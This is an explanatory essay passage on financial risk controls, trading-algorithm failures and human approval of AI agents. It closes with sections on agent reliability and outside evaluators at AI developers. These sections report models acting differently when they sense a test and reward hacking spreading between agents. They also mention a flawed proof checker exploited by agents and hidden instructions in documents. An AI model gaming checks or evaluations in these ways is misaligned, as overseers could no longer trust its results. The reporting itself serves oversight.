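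The backtest exposed these models only after the losses had begun. Value at risk falls when markets are calm, so banks were required to hold the least capital just before the crisis. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, says one goal of the reforms that followed was to correct the undercapitalisation of market risk, especially on instruments such as mortgage securities. In 2009 the Basel Committee made banks add a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a period of severe losses.

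The table's percentages assume that breaches are independent, but in a crisis they are not. The Committee warned in 1996 that a sudden change in markets could cause a string of breaches, and it allowed supervisors to be lenient when this happened, though only in extraordinary circumstances. After the market turmoil of March 2020, the European Union changed its law so that supervisors could disregard breaches that did not come from faults in the model. This was fair to individual banks, but models that fail together when markets change are a common-cause failure, and they fail when the banking system most needs capital.

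A bank can lower its measured risk by changing its model, as JPMorgan Chase did in 2012. An office in London, where one trader became known as the London Whale, had built up a very large position in credit derivatives, which pay out when companies default. In January the office exceeded its limits on value at risk. The bank then approved a new model, and the office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, back within the limits. The position eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

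JPMorgan's review later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably made prices look half as volatile as they were. The bank withdrew the model in May, and in 2013 it paid about $920 million in penalties. JPMorgan employees were judging a model their employer wanted to use, just as Boeing employees were judging their employer's plane when they acted for the FAA in certifying the 737 MAX.

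The Basel rules now require banks to backtest individual trading desks, as the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* describes, so the whole bank's results are less likely to hide one desk's bad model. A desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99% value at risk in a year must go back to the standard calculation. But a desk whose value at risk was half the correct figure would take about five months on average to pass that limit, and JPMorgan used its faulty model for less than four months.

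Test portfolios can reveal differences between banks' models before anyone loses money. In an exercise published in 2013, the Basel Committee gave 15 banks the same hypothetical portfolios and compared their models' results. For the most diversified portfolio, the highest capital figure was more than double the lowest, so the models could not all have been right.

### The floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much capital banks could save by using models. Under its *output floor*, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard calculation gives. If the standard calculation gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

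The floor in effect caps the benefit of an exemption. Supervisors don't have to establish how wrong a bank's model is, because even a very bad one can cut its capital requirement by only 27.5%. But the floor also brings back part of the problem with fixed weights. A bank whose models correctly give $60 billion can replace its safest assets with riskier ones in the same class until the models reach $72.5 billion, about a fifth more risk, without needing more capital.

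### American and European rules in 2026

*US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that American regulators had pushed for the floor but proposed new rules without it in March 2026. The largest American banks now calculate their capital both by the standard method and with models, and use whichever result is more binding, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. The proposal would replace the two calculations with one. Banks could no longer use models for credit and operational risk, but could still use them for trading. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* explains that trading produces frequent data, which allow banks to calibrate the models robustly. The distinction is sensible, because a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was bad.

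Banks would need approval to use trading models, and Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that each desk's model would have to be sufficiently robust. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would also replace value at risk with *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days. A position that loses $500 million on one day in 500 has a value at risk of zero, but an expected shortfall of about $40 million over the worst 2.5% of days. But if the model's data contain no such day, expected shortfall will also be close to zero.

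According to Barr, who dissented, the proposal would also cap a bank's capital requirement for trading at the amount given by the standard calculation. This could lower requirements even if banks' models were right on average. Suppose the correct figure and the standard figure are both $100 million, and a bank's model is equally likely to give $80 million or $120 million. With the cap, the bank would hold either $80 million or $100 million, an average of $90 million, because overestimates would no longer offset underestimates.

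Barr estimated that changes to trading capital and planned changes to stress tests would together cut the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, rejected "blind adherence" to international standards. On 1 December she told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt final rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

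The European Union has applied the Basel package, including a gradually rising output floor, since January 2025, except for the new trading rules, which it has twice postponed. The European Commission announced in June 2026 that these would apply from January 2027, with three years of relief for banks whose requirements would otherwise rise (*Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). Parliament and the member states had up to six months to object, and their review was still under way in August, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026). Britain is expected to apply the standard trading calculation from 2027 and the rules for models from 2028, according to the Council of the EU.

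The Commission said its relief was needed to keep European banks competitive with foreign ones. It did not argue that the banks' models had improved. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on New Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported calls for Europe to follow the United States on the day the American plan came out. Barr had warned of a "race to the bottom". When banks can point to easier rules abroad, supervisors may find it hard to keep a limit, regardless of backtest results.

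### Why automated trading got more rules

A trader working by hand can repeat a mistake only as fast as she can type or shout, which limits the damage. Automated trading removed that limit. A program doesn't tire or mistype, but it can send thousands of bad orders before anyone notices the first. Regulators therefore had to write rules to replace the protection that human slowness had provided.

The main American rule on automated trading is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. Some brokers had let fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges in the broker's name without checking the orders first. Brokers must now have automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset amount of credit or capital, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control the limits itself so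 that customers can't loosen them, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* explains that the rule is meant to protect other market participants as well as the broker.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American broker, broke the rule on 1 August 2012. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to 2005, when Knight moved code in its order-routing program and damaged an old function that it no longer used but had left in the program. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the old function on the eighth server. The function did not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

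The program sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes when it had 212 to fill. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the company within days, and a rival merged with it the next year.

Knight's engineers had several chances to stop the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Under pressure, even experts on a system can make a software failure worse. Once trading began, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers misbehave too.

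Much simpler controls would have worked. The SEC found that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the program with the orders going in. A program that counted both would have counted four million orders out against 212 in, and could have stopped trading within the first second or two without any information about the fault. Knight had limits on its total financial exposure but had not connected them to the account that held the unwanted shares. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes that a firm needs controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

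The market access rule had been in force for about a year, but the rule alone was not enough to prevent Knight's losses. Knight's annual review had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Few people had asked what would happen if the order router failed. The company paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost.

An error at Citigroup in May 2022 shows the advantage of a hard limit over a warning that the user can dismiss. A trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls automatically blocked $255 billion of it, but stopping the rest depended on the same trader heeding a long pop-up list of warnings. The trader dismissed the list, and the rest of the order went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. European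 share prices briefly fell, and British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

### Algorithm tests, kill switches and exams for programmers

Since January 2018, European rules have covered the trading programs themselves. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and before any substantial update, and keep the tests separate from live markets. It must initially limit how much the algorithm can trade, and watch it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It needs a *kill switch* that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and it must review its systems every year.

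Of these rules, a staged introduction and fast alerts would have helped Knight more than testing the new code, which would probably have found nothing because the code worked on the servers that had it. At Knight's average rate of nearly 1,500 orders a second, the program would still have sent about 7,400 orders in five seconds, but that is far fewer than four million. A kill switch would have saved most of the money if somebody had been willing to use it, but staff may hesitate because stopping all trading also loses a broker money and customers. Automatic limits don't depend on staff being willing to act.

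Since 2017 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's own regulator, has required people at member firms to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work day to day. They must pass the same exam as people who trade by hand, which covers matters such as market manipulation and how to handle customers' orders.

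The licensing requirement has moved from the person who placed the order to the person who decides how the program places it. No comparable rule makes a robotaxi's programmers pass a driving test, and one would add little, since nearly every engineer knows the basic traffic rules. Trading rules are less familiar, and a programmer who has never traded could easily write a profitable strategy without realising that it was illegal. But the exam tests only the programmer's knowledge, so it can't show whether the program works. Knight's failure came from old code and a careless installation, and a qualified trader could have made both mistakes.

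### AI agents that trade for customers

These rules were written for firms that build or at least control their trading programs. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers use AI agents to buy shares without a person approving each trade. The Deep Dive's *Robinhood Markets Gives AI Agents Authority to Execute Trades, Make Purchases* (2026) reports that the agent works in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. Like the output floor, this restriction limits the damage even if nobody knows how reliable the agent is.

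In a December 2025 report, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed what the user intended, or take so many steps that nobody could reconstruct why they had made a trade. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the monitoring FINRA discussed for generative AI, which includes logging prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model was used and when, and having people regularly check the results for errors or bias. Recording the version would let a firm connect a run of bad trades with a particular update, as Waymo did with its school-bus failures.

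SEC chairman Paul Atkins took a more permissive position in a 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they use and that the SEC will not dictate which models they choose. He pointed to electronic trading in the 1990s, when the SEC first gave new systems case-by-case relief and then wrote lighter rules for them. He also acknowledged that errors could spread very quickly if many firms adopt the same tools.

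Making firms responsible works well when the firm that chooses the tool also owes a duty to the customer. Knight, for instance, bore the loss from its own error. When customers bring an agent from another company, the broker can say that it only carried out their orders. Two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), and five colleagues noted in a June 2026 letter to Atkins that brokers disclose that they do not supervise or audit these agents and may not guarantee their output. The lawmakers asked whether using an agent reduces the broker's duties, what liability the developer has, and when the agent or its developer would have to register with the SEC.

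Registered firms that offer "robo-advisers", programs that choose investments from a customer's answers to a questionnaire, already owe customers the same legal duties as a human adviser. Those duties exist because an adviser may be incompetent or may recommend whatever pays her the most commission. A general-purpose AI agent could have both faults, since it may lack information about a customer's debts or retirement plans, and its developer might have a commercial reason to favour certain products.

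LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that the law is unclear on whether an autonomous agent gives "investment advice". If it does, the adviser might be the developer, the broker's platform or the firm that licenses the tool. The SEC may decide case by case through enforcement, which could take years of litigation. Until then, if a customer loses her savings, each company may regard another as responsible. The uncertainty could have much the same effect as exempting these agents from an adviser's duties, though nobody has granted such an exemption.

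Foster and Sherman also asked about herding. Agents that rely on similar models may react in the same way to the same news or false rumour. If 200,000 customers each had $5,000 of shares with such agents, and the agents all sold at once, the sales would total $1 billion. Every order would be small enough to pass a broker's limits, and each customer would have risked only the money in the separate account. American exchanges halt all trading if the market falls by 7% in a day, but a smaller company's shares could collapse without moving the market that far. Exchanges also pause trading in single shares after sharp moves, which gives people time to look for the cause, but perhaps not enough to change what the agents will do when trading resumes.

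## Human approval of what general-purpose AI agents do

A customer who lets an AI agent trade her shares can decide not to approve each order, because most of the risk is hers. A company has less freedom with its own payments and software, because its internal rules, its auditors or the law may require a second person to approve them. AI agents now prepare both, and a company that bought an agent to save time may well ask why a person must still approve everything it does.

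### Why offices want two signatures

*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a typical accounts department, one employee enters a payment, another approves it, and a third compares the bank statement with the books. An employee who can add a supplier to the system cannot also pay that supplier. The approver may notice a misplaced decimal point, and also makes theft harder because a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice.

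The British bank Barings let Nick Leeson both trade in Singapore and run the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses. They reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed in February 1995.

Similarly, a software engineer usually cannot put a change into use until a colleague has read and approved it. The SEC found that no second technician at the broker Knight Capital had checked the faulty installation and that no written procedure required one to.

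An agent's good record is evidence that it makes few mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it can't be used for theft. Even ten thousand correct payments to honest suppliers show little about how the agent would treat a dishonest one. Software has no use for stolen money, but a fraudster can steal through it by sending a convincing fake invoice or hiding instructions to the agent in a document. An employee who controls the agent's settings can also use it to steal.

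### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

Most of Article 14 is a standard, because it does not require a person to approve each action and the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks and autonomy. An agent that only pays invoices would usually not count as high-risk.

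Article 14 does contain one strict rule, for *remote biometric identification*. This means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

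A very accurate system still needs the check. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, one of them belongs to a wanted man, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. The software will produce about ten false matches and, at best, one true one. If each reviewer independently lets through a tenth of the false matches, the two together let through one in a hundred. If the second reviewer just countersigns the first one's decision, one in ten gets through. This is presumably why the Act requires separate verification.

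Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The December 2027 date applies to biometric identification. Article 14 has no exception for a system with a good record, and a second program cannot replace either of the two people.

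### Capability and reliability

Developers usually report the share of test tasks that an agent completes. This average measures capability, and it can be the same for agents that differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a company's tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70%, while the other has a 70% chance of success at every task. If each tries every task five times, the first succeeds on all five attempts at 70% of tasks and the second at about 17%.

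*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this kind of consistency, along with robustness to small changes, the ability to predict failure, and the severity of the harm when an agent breaks a rule. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or issuing a refund. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time.

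Over those two years the models completed many more tasks, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Even the newest models often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did worse when the same request was reworded. An office might get different results from "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

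The newest models broke far fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, a mistake that a second signature on a payment should catch. The customer-service results rest on very few tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Even if an agent committed no serious violation in all 130 runs, and the runs were independent, its true rate of serious violations could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the rule of three.

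A single safety score can also mislead. The researchers multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. An office could tolerate the minor violations, but a severe one might mean losing its customer database. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate warning.

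METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates an agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the agent has a given chance of completing. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. In August 2025, it put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% chance of success and 25 minutes for an 80% chance. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, that November, were about twice as long at 50% (4 hours 49 minutes) but almost the same at 80% (27 minutes).

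By February 2026, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours, meaning it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human that long. The 95% interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because the test had too few tasks that were hard for the model. An office would want a success rate well above 80%. Extending the smooth curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.5's results gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. A few faulty test tasks could produce that figure, so it is not a serious estimate, but it shows that an employer who needs 99% success can learn little from a 50% horizon.

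### A hundred steps at 99%

Long tasks are hard partly because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, then its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make a mistake on only one step in 10,000.

Checking the work along the way helps a lot if the reviewer catches most mistakes. If a reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten before the next step, the effective error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the agent completes about 90% of the tasks. If the reviewer catches only one in ten, the agent completes 40%, barely more than with no check.

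The calculation overstates the risk in many real tasks, because agents often notice that a step has failed and try again, and a bad web search rarely does much harm. But a few steps, such as sending money or deleting old files, are hard to undo. One careful approval before such a step will probably prevent more harm than a hundred quick ones spread across the task.

### Why an engine's record is easier to trust

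An approval rule can produce evidence about an agent's reliability while the rule is still in force, much as the FAA could count engine shutdowns while its limits on twin-engine airliners still applied. The agent has to propose each payment for a person to approve or reject, so a company can count the rejected proposals without those payments being made.

However, an engine does much the same job on every flight, while a general-purpose agent may pay domestic invoices for months and then be asked to refund a foreign customer through a bank it has never dealt with. The agent's abilities also depend on its *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, warned that testing the model alone can miss the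 harness's effects. A company should therefore keep a separate record for each combination of model and harness, as the FAA does for airframes and engines.

Few of those records will last long enough to show that an agent is reliable. By the rule of three, showing that an agent proposes a wrong payment less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 payments without an error. A company that makes 200 payments a day would need 150 days. Developers often release a new model sooner, and then the company has to start again or assume that the new one is at least as reliable.

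Unlike an engine, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, mixed transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of being tested or overseen affects how models behave. An agent's record while a person approves every request may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do without that approval. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is also hard to tell whether a model that scores well on alignment tests behaves well or has merely learned in training to do well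 on those tests.

A company might try to solve these problems by having a second model approve the first one's work. The second model would catch some mistakes, but it is a weaker check than its own error rate suggests, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, a form of common-cause failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

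### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up *reward hacking* from one another. An agent reward hacks when it gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how the task is checked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this behaviour, with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

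Some of the agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Seeing the teammate's cheating rejected did little to prevent this, so catching a cheat may not stop cheating from spreading if other agents can see the attempt. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

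This matters a lot if one agent approves another's work. Suppose each has a 2% chance of cheating on a task. If they cheat independently, both cheat once in 2,500 tasks. If the approver's chance rises to 44% when the other agent cheats, both cheat about once in 114 tasks, 22 times as often.

Cheating has also spread between agents outside such experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

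Incidents alone do not show how strong the influence is. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in another case, the agents that found a message board about cheating were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments partly answer that objection because they included agents that seldom cheated alone. But cheating on a test task differs from approving a false invoice, so the 44% may not carry over to an accounts department.

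### Approval by habit

A human approver may not be much of a safeguard either. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead it sent nearly $900 million, repaying the whole loan with its own money. One person entered the payment, another checked it, and a third gave final approval, but all three misunderstood the same settings in the payment program. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and Citibank needed two years in court to establish its right to the money.

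People who use AI agents approve most of the actions that agents propose. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Many users stop reading requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had apparently switched from approving each action to watching for problems.

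Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a 93% approval rate does not prove that people approve by habit. To find out whether they do, a company can plant bad requests and count how many they approve. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The design of a request also affects whether people approve it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that Chrome users clicked through 70% of the browser's warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through 33%.

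Suppose that one proposed payment in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong payment costs $20,000, and each approval takes $3 of staff time. Unchecked errors then cost an average of $20 per payment. An approver who catches 90% of them saves $18 per payment, more than the $3 her time costs, but one who approves by habit and catches only 10% saves $2. On these invented figures, the rule is justified under the basic inequality only if the approver checks payments carefully.

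Companies can use that result to argue for dropping the approver, and if she catches nothing, they have a point. But a company could instead have her review fewer payments. If 5% of payments carry most of the risk, such as large ones and any to a new supplier or a changed bank account, she could review only those and spend twenty times as long on each at the same cost. The agent could make the remaining payments without approval, up to a daily limit that it cannot change.

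This would exempt types of payment rather than an agent, so the company would not have to start again with every new model. It would still need to check a random sample of the small payments, since a thief who knows the threshold will stay below it. Someone who can be dismissed or prosecuted would still have to answer for the large payments.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* similarly recommends that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably may be useful if a person checks its work but unacceptable if no one does. The researchers also warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

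### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

A company can count the errors an agent makes in the company's accounts, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model or whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what developers chose to tell them.

An outside review can be useful even when the reviewer agrees with the developer. METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small, coarse staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An authority that judged a request for relief only by whether its conclusion was right would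 miss such faults.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators also need to work inside AI developers. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the developer might have been using it internally for months. Some of the worst risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

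On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within those categories.

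These terms are better than the earlier ones. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it did neither. The right to redact can matter a great deal, however. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

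### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) published contract terms that required outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

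Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

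Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter limits. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, with access that Transluce calls "not comparable" to an employee's. They will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI is covering its computing costs.

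Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That is plainly true for at least one of the four, according to Transluce's own description.

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but they have the legal power to see what they ask for, and their agency can order a bank to change. METR and Transluce work by agreement with the developer, and their main power is to publish, so a redaction limits them more than it would limit a bank examiner.

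Funding evaluators independently is another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Yet *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture's independence will depend on where Anthropic's money goes. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.
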